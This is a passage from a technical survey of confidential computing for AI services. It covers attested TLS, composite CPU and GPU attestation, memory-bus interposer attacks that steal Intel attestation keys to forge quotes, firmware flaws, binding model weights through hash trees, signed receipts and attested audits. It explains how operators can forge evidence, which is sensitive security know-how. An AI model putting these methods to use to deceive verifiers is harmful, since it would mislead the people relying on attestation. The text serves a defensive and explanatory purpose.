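In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) modeled seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during this opening exchange. They used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and found that all seven allowed relays. A method that includes only the client's nonce is the easiest to defeat, because an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine VM, as slides by Sardar (2026) illustrate. Methods that include the server's public key fail only if the private key leaks. The flaw is publicly registered as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026 one vendor, Privasys, had moved to a different method, while the draft still listed systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta as vulnerable.

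How much this matters depends on how easily a key can leak from a VM. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering physical attacks, assumes an attacker needs physical access to the machine to get the key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that software in the VM generates the key and can do so badly. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signaling success, though they do not claim that it exposed the keys of any attested-TLS system. They also advocate the alternative, but several vendors have published advisories confirming the flaw in their own products.

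Their remedy is to attest after the opening exchange, when the evidence can include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. Gu, Chen and colleagues instead have the VM attest to its gʸ for the current connection, while client-side software holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. An attacker with a stolen certificate key still can't pass the check, because it has no evidence for its own gʸ. They built this for confidential VMs on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon, without changing the applications or their TLS software.

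A second weakness is that the user may not know whose machine they have reached. Some forms of attested TLS send the evidence in place of the usual certificate, which identifies the company behind the server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, showed that an attacker can divert such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm while every such TEE is secure, but a single compromised one could be used against all users of the software. Checking an ordinary certificate as well makes the attack harder, because the attacker then also needs the company's credentials.

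In large services, TLS connections often end at a gateway that spreads requests across many servers. To keep the gateway from reading a request, the user's software has to encrypt it a second time, to a key held inside the VM. Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service does this, and Apple's devices also encrypt requests to particular servers behind the gateway.

### Who checks the GPU

In the steps above, the VM checks the GPU, but there are two other arrangements. In all three, the user has to trust Intel and NVIDIA as chip makers. The arrangements differ in whom else the user has to trust.

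The supplier can check both reports itself, which adds no party beyond the two chip makers. But its verifier then needs current reference values and revocation lists for both kinds of hardware, unless it accepts a token from NVIDIA's attestation service in place of the raw GPU report.

Alternatively, a service can combine the two. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service, receives a quote and GPU evidence from software in the VM. It verifies the quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. It then includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own token, which can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no token unless it uses an optional local verifier for the GPU evidence.

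This arrangement adds no new company to trust, but it adds a service that can make mistakes. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service, judged it not malicious, and reported it to Intel. A user who reads only the service's verdict makes the service, rather than the hardware, the root of trust. CENSUS advises users to compare the fields in the token with the original quote.

In some systems, a broker fills this position and also holds secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a broker called Trustee, which checks the evidence from both chips, by default with the help of NVIDIA's service, and releases a secret only if the evidence passes. The secret's owner has to run Trustee somewhere the owner trusts. If the operator ran it, the owner would be relying on the operator to enforce the check.

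In the third arrangement, the supplier checks only the VM and relies on the VM's measured software to reject a bad GPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a working service of this general kind on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. The service's measurements cover the VM's image and a policy that fixes which programs may start and with which commands. The user's software can be simple because it handles only one report, but the supplier must know that the measured software performs the GPU check and stops if the check fails. That assurance comes from a reproducible build or from the word of the developer or an auditor.

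Checking the GPU at startup also saves time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds for joint attestation of a TDX VM and an H200, a later GPU of the H100's generation. The verifier ran on the same machine, so a check over the internet would take longer.

### Whether both reports come from one machine

A quote identifies a processor and a GPU report identifies a GPU, but NVIDIA's GPUs do not bind their signed reports to a specific VM, according to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. An operator could therefore present a valid report from an H100 in another building while running the model on an unprotected GPU, whose memory it can read. Researchers have demonstrated this with a borrowed report after extracting an Intel attestation key.

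They needed that key because honest software in the VM requests the report from the GPU it is about to use and would not normally pass along one from elsewhere. The link between the two chips therefore depends on the VM's software, and the quote is the evidence for that software. If an operator can forge the quote, neither half of the composite check can be relied on, even though the GPU report is genuine.

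Using the same nonce for both reports shows that the processor and GPU answered the same challenge, but not that the GPU is local, because an operator can forward a nonce to a distant GPU as easily as to a local one.

Placing the GPU's report inside the processor's works better. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace in which anonymous owners rent out their servers. About every 72 minutes, each VM receives a new nonce, collects the GPU evidence, and embeds it in the report data field of a new quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of the evidence. An operator cannot replace the GPU report afterwards without invalidating the processor's signature. The marketplace also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first attested, which makes it harder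 to move the VM to another site. Users must trust both the marketplace's own key broker and Intel Trust Authority.

The processor's signature covers the GPU report, but the GPU signs nothing about the processor, so someone with a stolen Intel attestation key could embed any GPU report.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed standard for composite results, written for Azure by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. It includes an optional entry for whether all components are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown, but the July 2026 draft does not define what proof a verifier needs before entering "true". The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after setup and that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. The second assumption excludes any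 model split across several GPUs.

### The CENSUS evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested how much of this a customer could do on rented machines. Its April 2025 report covers early-access Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's composite attestation did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the firm linked the processor and GPU checks by hand.

It describes a server program for the VM and a client to test the server. The client sent a nonce over an unencrypted connection. The server created a new key pair and a certificate, then returned the certificate with a quote whose report data contained the nonce and the certificate's hash. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server presented the same certificate. The VM then attested its GPU through NVIDIA's service and passed the resulting token to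 the client over this connection. The client checked the token against its own policy before uploading any work.

This chain ties the GPU's token to a connection that ends in the attested VM. But the VM, not the client, chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client had to trust the VM's software to make sure the GPU report was new, just as it would if the VM had done the whole check.

Most of the processor evidence passed verification. The certificates led to Intel's root key, as documented. CENSUS built its own Ubuntu system image and predicted the value of one startup register, which matched the value in the quote. It did not try to predict another register, whose value depends on events during startup. It also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the published hash.

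Customers still had to trust Google and Intel about what two lower layers do. Google provided a tool for checking the measurement of the VM's startup firmware, but not the firmware's source code. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and reproduce its hash. Customers could confirm only that both components matched the companies' values. CENSUS also noted that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key, so Intel could sign a false quote that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely.

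Some of these results may be out of date. Intel's documentation from June 2026 lists composite attestation for the H100 and the newer B200, both on customers' own hardware and at "certain" cloud providers. It does not name the providers, so it is unclear whether the service now works on Google Cloud. It also does not address the closed firmware or the TDX module. A software update in the cloud would not remove the need to check the driver through the processor's evidence, or Intel's power to certify false keys, because both come from the design of the hardware.

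## How physical access to a server lets an operator forge the evidence

Intel could sign a false quote because it controls the keys behind every quote. An operator with physical access to a server can do the same by stealing one of those keys. TDX keeps its signing keys in the server's main memory, which sits on modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but an operator can fit a device called an *interposer* between the processor and a memory module and record the encrypted data passing through. In 2025, researchers showed that such recordings are enough to recover a key.

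### Why encrypted memory leaks

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. The result depends only on the encryption key, the memory address and the data:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. An observer without the key cannot decrypt the ciphertext but can recognize when it repeats.

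Suppose a toy signing program handles its secret key two bits at a time and writes each pair to the same address. Only four ciphertexts can then appear:

| Data | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7F |
| 01 | 2C |
| 10 | B1 |
| 11 | 94 |

The observer does not have this table, but records 2C, 94, 2C, 7F. Only the first and third values match, which leaves 24 of the 256 possible eight-bit keys. If the observer also works out which ciphertext stands for which pair, perhaps by watching the program process known data, they can read the whole key, 01 11 01 00, from the recording.

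Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) describes the same weakness in Intel processors. The processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, and an observer who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block. Sixteen bytes have too many possible values to list, so the method works only where a program uses few of them. Signing programs often use only a few. To save time, they may calculate a table with one entry for each possible value of a small piece of the key, then look up the pieces in turn.

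### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to take a signing key from a current Intel server. They bought supplies secondhand, and their equipment cost less than $1,000. They contrast this with an estimate of about $170,000, which they trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The low cost matters because companies that rely on TEEs had often dismissed such attacks as practical only for well-funded laboratories.

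The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, both with DDR5, the current type of server memory. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors.

A second Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key with a *provisioning certification key*, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. Chuang and colleagues recovered the provisioning certification key by watching this program's memory traffic. The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating for a server's security updates.

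With that key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote they liked, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. It reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged quote verified as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

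If the operator in the construction dispute had such a key, it could copy the measurements of the agreed software into a quote, add the supplier's nonce and a hash of its own public key, and sign the quote. Every check would succeed, and the supplier would encrypt its cost records to the operator's key. The operator has to steal a provisioning key only once, and can take it from a different server than the one that handles the records.

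Forged quotes also let the researchers pass off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running applications in TDX. A programming notebook application and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA attestation while running outside any TEE.

They did not break the GPU itself or extract any NVIDIA chip's fused key or attestation key. They also did not break AES, which still hid any data they could not match to a known value.

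The result for AMD was also narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM, but they did not report taking the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. According to *TEE Anchor*, SGX and TDX are the systems that expose their attestation keys by holding them in main memory. Even so, an AMD server could produce a genuine report while the operator steals the private key that protects the user's connection. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a VM's ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device attached to the memory.

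Better protection for Intel's signing programs would not have been enough either, because the researchers also took a private key directly from an application, the blockchain network Secret, without attacking attestation. That key gave them the master key shared by all of the network's validating machines.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks published a few weeks before TEE.fail worked on the older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, was by largely the same researchers as TEE.fail and also recorded encrypted traffic. It extracted an SGX signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer's essay.

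Battering RAM tampers with memory as well as observing it. The device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or restore an old copy. KU Leuven, the researchers' university, says the device cost less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack defeats both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

The same team's 2024 BadRAM attack used memory modules that reported a false size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that included checks at startup. Battering RAM evades those checks because its device behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses afterwards.

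### Whether a guarded data center is enough

The chip makers do not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail*, Intel repeats that its products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). After WireTap, Intel advised keeping servers in secure buildings and using cloud providers with independent physical security, The Hacker News reported.

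For physical attacks, Intel's technical paper lists partial protection of confidentiality and no protection against replayed data. Confidentiality holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing a memory module from a machine that has been switched off.

Guards make the attack harder for outsiders. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and get the recordings out, and several people would probably notice.

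Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home if it passes attestation. The owner has unlimited, unsupervised access to the server and a financial reason to cheat.

The objection is weaker when different companies run the AI service and own the hardware. If the service in the construction dispute rents its servers from a large cloud company, its staff cannot open them. But a quote does not include the processor's location, so the service could buy one server, extract its key, and claim to be running in the cloud company's building. A guarded building therefore helps protect the two firms from the service only if another company owns it and the firms can confirm that their records are going there.

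### Lists of approved processors

A forged quote still identifies the processor that supplied the stolen key. Intel's certificate for each provisioning key includes a number unique to the chip, and an attacker cannot change the number without invalidating Intel's signature. A verifier can therefore keep a list of processors in trusted buildings and reject quotes from all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects began to adopt them after the attack.

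*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, describes how to maintain the list with ordinary certificates. The organization that manages the servers reads each chip's number from the manufacturer's signed data and signs a certificate containing it. After the usual attestation checks, the verifier compares the number in the evidence with the number in the certificate. The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel's systems. The organization can revoke a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for the manufacturer.

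AMD and Intel have their own versions, each covering only that company's processors. AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key that replaces a chip's usual one, so that a report shows which company it came from. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner of Intel processors sign a statement about them. The Ritual engineer writes that the Intel tools had not shipped, while *TEE Anchor*, which appears to be the later account, says that Intel includes the scheme in its attestation software.

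All these lists depend on the organization that signs them. *TEE Anchor* excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and leaves the organization responsible for its supply chain. Someone might have extracted a key before the organization bought the server. Intel's factory reset offers some protection because it gives the server a new identity and makes endorsements of the old one useless.

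### Proof of location

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second root of trust that belongs to the data center's owner. This is typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its software equivalent that signs measurements of a machine's startup. The verifier checks that the confidential VM's evidence and the TPM's evidence belong together, and that the owner has certified the TPM. Apple's servers in Google's data centers also combine two roots of trust.

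Phala has designed a version for Google Cloud. The VM obtains a TDX quote, hashes it, and has Google's virtual TPM sign the hash together with the startup measurements:

TPM quote = Sign(startup measurements, Hash(TDX quote))

The verifier has to check those startup measurements too. Otherwise, an attacker could rent an ordinary VM from Google and have its TPM sign the hash of a quote forged elsewhere.

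Using a TPM adds delay and another component that can fail. A virtual TPM takes about 300 milliseconds to produce a signature and a physical one takes about 550, according to figures cited in *TEE Anchor*. Researchers have attacked some TPMs without physical access.

Cloud companies differ in whether they let a user check that a VM is running in their data centers. Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential VM a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft, which shows that the VM is running in Azure. The Ritual engineer found no equivalent in Google's TDX quotes. Google publishes its startup firmware as a binary, so the engineer could run it at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data center. According to the engineer's essay, Google was working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, notes that Google does certify its virtual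 TPMs, but that each cloud company uses a different format, which a verifier has to support separately.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance keep a public registry that maps processor numbers to buildings, and several of them have to sign each entry, according to zkVerify (2025), a member. The registry does not require the cloud company's signature. The Ritual engineer says that in the only working version, people confirm in person who controls each processor. In-person checks would be hard to extend to a large cloud company's servers.

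These methods change whom the two firms have to trust. If the AI service might cheat but the cloud company has no interest in the dispute, proof of location removes the service's easiest way to forge a quote. It does not protect against a cloud company that attacks its own servers, which is the threat confidential computing was supposed to remove. The blockchain networks have accepted having to trust the cloud company. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a server or added restrictions. Secret, for example, admits servers on Azure automatically and requires approval or a vote for others.

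### Changing the memory encryption

New hardware could remove the weakness. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. They also detected replayed data. But Chuang and colleagues say this design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and that Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to reach a terabyte.

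To vary the encryption, the processor must store an extra value for each piece of memory so that it can decrypt the data later. Just one extra byte for every 64 would take up 16 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte of memory. The processor would also have to read that value and protect it from tampering.

Intel offers a mode that stores a short authentication code with each 64-byte line. This mode detects some changes to the data, but it leaves the encryption deterministic and does not stop an attacker from replaying an old line with its old code.

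Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Programmers can protect individual secrets by mixing in new random data on every write, but this takes more storage. Intel warns in its paper that adding random data only once makes the observer's dictionary larger but does not prevent the attack. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

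### Flaws that updates can repair

Many other flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP are in firmware, and the chip makers repair them regularly. On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for a group of flaws in its TDX module that it rated high severity. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), flaws in the TDX firmware could let someone who controls the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a VM's memory. Google had already updated its servers. In April, Google Cloud reported that it had fixed a flaw in AMD's firmware that let a malicious host change how the processor routes certain memory requests, exposing VMs protected by SEV-SNP.

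Such flaws can be as serious as a physical attack until they are fixed. Google's researchers found one in a TDX feature for moving a running VM between servers. The flaw would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise" TDX's guarantees, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*.

A user also needs evidence that the operator installed the update. Attestation reports therefore state the firmware's security version, and the verifier can reject versions below a minimum. But an attacker who stole a signing key through the old flaw could sign a report that claims the new version. To prevent this, AMD derives a different signing key for each version. The processor starts from a secret seed fixed in the chip and hashes it repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions:

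seed for version v − 1 = Hash(seed for version v)

Suppose an attacker breaks firmware version 7 and steals its seed. The attacker can hash that seed to get the one for version 6, but cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 8. AMD certifies the keys for each version separately, so once the supplier's verifier requires version 8, it rejects everything the attacker can sign. Intel's signing keys also change with each security update. An update does not protect records that an attacker has already copied, and a verifier that never raises its minimum version will keep accepting the old keys.

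This recovery does not work against TEE.fail. After an update, the new signing key passes through the same memory, and an operator with an interposer can steal that key too. Intel could revoke a particular processor's certificate, but someone would first have to discover the theft. Revoking the certificates of all affected processors would also disable servers run by honest operators.

Fixing some flaws requires new reference values as well as new firmware. When a VM starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the VM's kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, researchers used the tables to take control of a VM whose measurements still looked correct. TDX can measure the tables, but the Ritual engineer found that Google published no signed values to compare those measurements with.

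AMD's version scheme also depends on keeping the original seed secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host's software and firmware, but no physical access. The chip prevented software from reading the seed directly, but did not properly prevent changes to the fuses that store it. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for every version and forge a report that claims any firmware, including updates that AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Most of their proposed fixes involve changes to the chip's fuses or permanent startup code, which an operator cannot install on a server already in use.

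## How model weights are tied to the evidence

Even if nobody has stolen a key and all the firmware is current, the supplier's verifier cannot determine from the quote which model the server uses. The processor measures a confidential VM as it starts, but the serving program reads the weights from disk later. Swapping in a cheaper model would therefore not change any measurement in the quote or in the GPU's report.

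The hardware does not measure the weights itself, so designers use software that it does measure to check them. Either a startup program hashes the weights and stops if the hash is wrong, or the operating system checks every disk block as it reads it.

### Hashing the weights at startup

In the simpler method, a program in the VM's measured image reads the weights into protected memory, computes a single hash, and compares it with the value in its configuration. Alternatively, the user can make the comparison. In *Attestable Audit*, for example, the server includes the hash in its attestation evidence, such as in the report data field. Either way, users can trust the hash because they have checked the program that computed it.

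Duddu and He tested this on a server with an H100, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Hashing, which happens once per startup, took 58 to 65 seconds per model. At the same speed, a model with 70 billion weights would take about ten minutes.

The program has to hash the copy of the weights that the model will use. If it hashes the file on disk and the serving program then reads the file again, the host can supply the genuine weights the first time and different ones the second. Duddu and He avoid this by hashing the copy in protected memory. Data too large to keep there has to be checked each time it is read.

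A hash also exposes a quantized file, which statistical tests of a model's answers could barely detect.

### A disk that checks every block

A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, makes it possible to check any small part of a large file against one short value. Consider a weight file of 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The tool that builds the tree divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into blocks of the same size, 128 to a block, then hashes those blocks, and continues until only one block remains:

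| Level | Contents | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| File | Model weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the file's blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the *root hash*. It is 32 bytes long, and changing any bit of the file changes it. The four levels of hashes take up 1.1 GB, or 0.8 percent of the file's size.

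To check one block of weights, the operating system hashes it and compares the result with its entry in level 1 of the hash tree. It then hashes the level 1 block containing that entry and compares the result with the entry in level 2, and so on up to the fifth hash, which must equal the root hash. Only the root hash has to come from a trusted source. The tree can be stored on the operator's disk, because a false entry would fail the same check.

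The Linux component dm-verity does this on every read. If a block does not match, dm-verity returns an error instead of the data, so the serving program never receives the altered weights. Android phones have used the same method since 2013 to protect their system software.

### Tinfoil's boot chain

Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, has published a complete design of this kind. As Tinfoil (2026) explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, its open-source tool Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from the hosting site Hugging Face, packs it into a read-only disk image, and computes the root hash. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash then goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the options that the VM's kernel receives at startup. The processor measures those options:

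measurement → Hash(configuration file) → root hash → weights

The server starts in this order:

1. The processor measures the startup firmware.
2. It measures the kernel and its startup options, which include the hash of the configuration file.
3. Startup code checks that the configuration file on disk has that hash.
4. The kernel opens the disk image with the weights, and dm-verity checks it against the root hash in the configuration file.
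5. The serving program starts and loads the model.

The startup code also checks each GPU's attestation report and aborts if the check fails. The user's software compares the VM's measurements with values that Tinfoil publishes in Sigstore, a public log.

If the two firms choose a public model, they can check for themselves what the root hash represents by downloading the same version, running Modelwrap and comparing the result. Packing a 183 GB model took about four minutes in Tinfoil's tests, and a 554 GB model took about 13.

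The checks made loading from a fast disk about 80 percent slower, but a server normally loads its model only once. After loading, dm-verity no longer checks the weights, which then depend on the same isolation that protects the rest of the VM and the GPU.

dm-verity only guarantees what comes from that disk. A serving program could still download other weights from the internet, so users also need to know that the measured program loads its model from the checked disk and nowhere else. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its security-critical components, and its VM image has a reproducible build.

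Signing the model files is a weaker alternative. The server would check the signature once, and a malicious host could change the disk afterwards.

### From the server to a single answer

The boot chain shows which weights a server can load. To know which weights produced a particular answer, the user also has to know which server gave it.

Tinfoil's users connect to a router that runs in its own confidential VM and forwards requests to the model servers. The router's program contains a fixed list that links each model name to a public code repository. The router admits a server only if its measurements match the latest release in the repository listed for its model. Tinfoil cannot link a name to a different repository without changing the router's measurement, which users check. But Tinfoil could publish a new release with different weights in the same repository. The change would be public,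 but the router would accept it. The firms would therefore need to check the release as well as the model's name.

Each response identifies the server that produced it. The model servers restrict incoming connections, so users often cannot check that server themselves and rely on the router's code to do it.

This evidence is useful only to the person on the connection. If the supplier later disputes the award in court, the contractor cannot use a recording of the session to prove what the model answered. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so either could have fabricated the recording.

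A signed receipt solves this problem. In Duddu and He's design, the VM first signs a hash of the weights and a hash of the input. It then signs a third hash that links them to the answer:

receipt = Sign(Hash(system prompt, signed input hash, signed weight hash, answer), nonce)

A court with the receipt, the prompt, the records and the answer can recompute the hashes and see whether they match.

The VM creates a signing key, has the hardware attest to it once, and then signs receipts itself, because requesting a new quote from the processor for each receipt would be slow. In one of Duddu and He's applications, signing each result in hardware added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time, while signing with the VM's own key added 0.003 to 0.005 percent.

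A hash tree can reduce the cost further by covering many answers with one signature. Suppose the server answers users A, B, C and D at about the same time. It hashes each user's request and answer to get four values, L(A) to L(D), and signs only the root:

root = Hash(Hash(L(A), L(B)), Hash(L(C), L(D)))

User C receives L(D), the combined hash of L(A) and L(B), and the signed root. C can compute L(C) from their own request and answer, then combine it with the first two values to get the root. For a batch of a million answers, each user would need only 20 extra hashes. If the server mixes a random number into each user's value, C cannot find out D's answer by hashing guesses.

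*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies receipts to a problem much like the construction dispute. A grant applicant wants evidence of how an AI system scored a proposal. The TEE hashes the output and the complete model input, including the system prompt and scoring rubric. It signs these hashes together with its own measurement and a timestamp from an outside authority.

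A receipt is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the signing key. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes receipts that ordinary AI services could issue without trusted hardware. For streamed answers, each piece's hash feeds into the next, so a missing or reordered piece changes the final value. The paper acknowledges that such a receipt does not prove which weights the service used or rule out a hidden prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects more generally that a receipt signed by the provider comes from the party users suspect of cheating. A key that exists only inside a measured VM answers much of this objection, provided the operator has not extracted the key or forged the attestation behind it.

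### What can still vary

The right weights can still give an answer that the firms did not agree to. Several other things affect the result, and a hash of the weight file covers none of them:

| What can vary | How it changes the answer | What evidence would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization after loading | The software rounds the weights, or its stored results for earlier tokens, to save memory | Serving program and launch settings in the measurements |
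| Adapters | A small file of extra weights modifies the model | One hash for the model and its adapter together |
| System prompt | The software adds instructions to the request | A hash of the complete input in the receipt |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and random seed affect which token the model picks | Agreed settings and seed in the receipt |
| Routing | A different server answers | A signature from the model server's own key |

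According to Song, a provider can also save money by shortening long documents, using fewer parts of the model for each token, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Fixed, measured serving software can rule these out, but someone has to read its code and settings to confirm that it does.

Duddu and He's receipt does not list the sampling settings. If the server picks tokens at random, the contractor could submit the same records twenty times and show the court only the most favorable answer, with a valid receipt for it.

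*EigenAI* (2026) addresses this by having each signed request specify the software container, GPU type, driver version, sampling rule and random seed. Repeating a request in the same environment produces an identical answer, so the contractor gains nothing by asking twenty times. An auditor with access to the model and the records can also repeat the run and check the result. The contractor could still try slightly different wordings, but the hash of the input would then not match the hash of the agreed prompt.

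### Secret weights and attested audits

Many companies keep their weights secret, and Tinfoil's system also supports this. A customer can build the disk image from private weights, encrypt it, and release the key only to a VM that passes attestation. Users then see the same root hash each time and know that the model has not changed. But they cannot download the weights and compute the hash themselves, so they do not know what the model is. It could be smaller than advertised, or someone could have trained it to favor contractors.

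*Attestable Audit*, the October 2026 proposal that gives part of this answer, has a second program test the model inside a TEE. The auditing program must be public so that anyone can check its measurement. It loads the secret weights, hashes them, runs a benchmark, and obtains an attestation report that serves as a certificate:

certificate = Sign(auditor's measurement, Hash(weight hash, test settings, score))

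When the supplier later connects to the AI service, the serving program reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If this hash matches the one in the certificate, the supplier knows that the model on the server is the one that got the score. The supplier never sees the weights. The developer can reuse the certificate for any number of servers, but has to run the test again if the chip maker revokes the firmware version that the auditor ran on.

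*Attestable Audit* only sketches this use. Its prototype runs a security scanner on Python code inside SGX, with no language model or GPU. Other projects show that the missing part is feasible. For example, *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal with a similar name, ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in a prototype.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has since tested GLM-5.1, a much larger model with about 744 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the experiment, which used Tinfoil's platform. The auditor supplies the test and the developer supplies the weights, which stay in the protected environment. The auditor receives only the results that both sides agreed to release.

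Pour Demain's tools also recorded the model's internal activations, which reveal more about the model than its answers do. With these tools, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33 percent on eight H200s, compared with 6.7 percent with ordinary serving software. CUDA graphs normally keep the slowdown small, but the tools cannot record activations while the server uses them.

A genuine certificate can still be misleading, because the developer can test many models or run many benchmarks and show only the good results. *Attestable Audit* therefore recommends that users specify in advance which tests they require. That helps against selective reporting, but a developer who knows the questions can train the model on them. Keeping the questions secret from the developer, as Pour Demain's setup allows, is a better defense.

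The score also applies only to the conditions of the test. The contractor and the supplier can learn little about whether a secret model favors contractors from a high score on a general legal exam. They would need a test with matched disputes in which only the roles change, run with the same system prompt, adapters and sampling settings that the service will use. Even then, the certificate would cover only the model's behavior on those disputes, and the model could behave differently on theirs.

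The certificate also depends on the hardware. A developer that ran the auditor on its own server could extract the signing key with a TEE.fail attack and forge any score. Because certificates are reusable, the developer could use one forgery for every later deployment. *Attestable Audit* recommends running the auditor on hardware that belongs to a neutral party, such as a cloud company. The firms would then have to trust that company for the test, even if another company owned the server that handled their records.

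### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that a model with a particular hash, or other commitment, produced a particular answer. The verifier does not have to trust Intel, NVIDIA or the operator, and a stolen attestation key does not help an attacker forge a proof. Proofs do not require NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, whereas Song notes that attestation schemes built on those GPUs do not extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

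Proving a model's computation is quickly getting faster but is still slow. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the complete computation of a 32-billion-parameter model on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Solberg's shorter run works out to about 2,660 tokens per minute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives 86 to 174 tokens per minute for a leading system that proves whole generated answers, although the models and machines differ.

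Sable proves an integer version of the model because rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can vary from run to run. The integer version picked the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions, and scored 81.8 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. The two firms would have to agree to use this version.

The proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at about 135 megabytes, and it does not fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a 400-billion-parameter model with proofs of about 19 megabytes. But by default each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve does not check random sampling. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server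 with eight H100s needs to read the same input.

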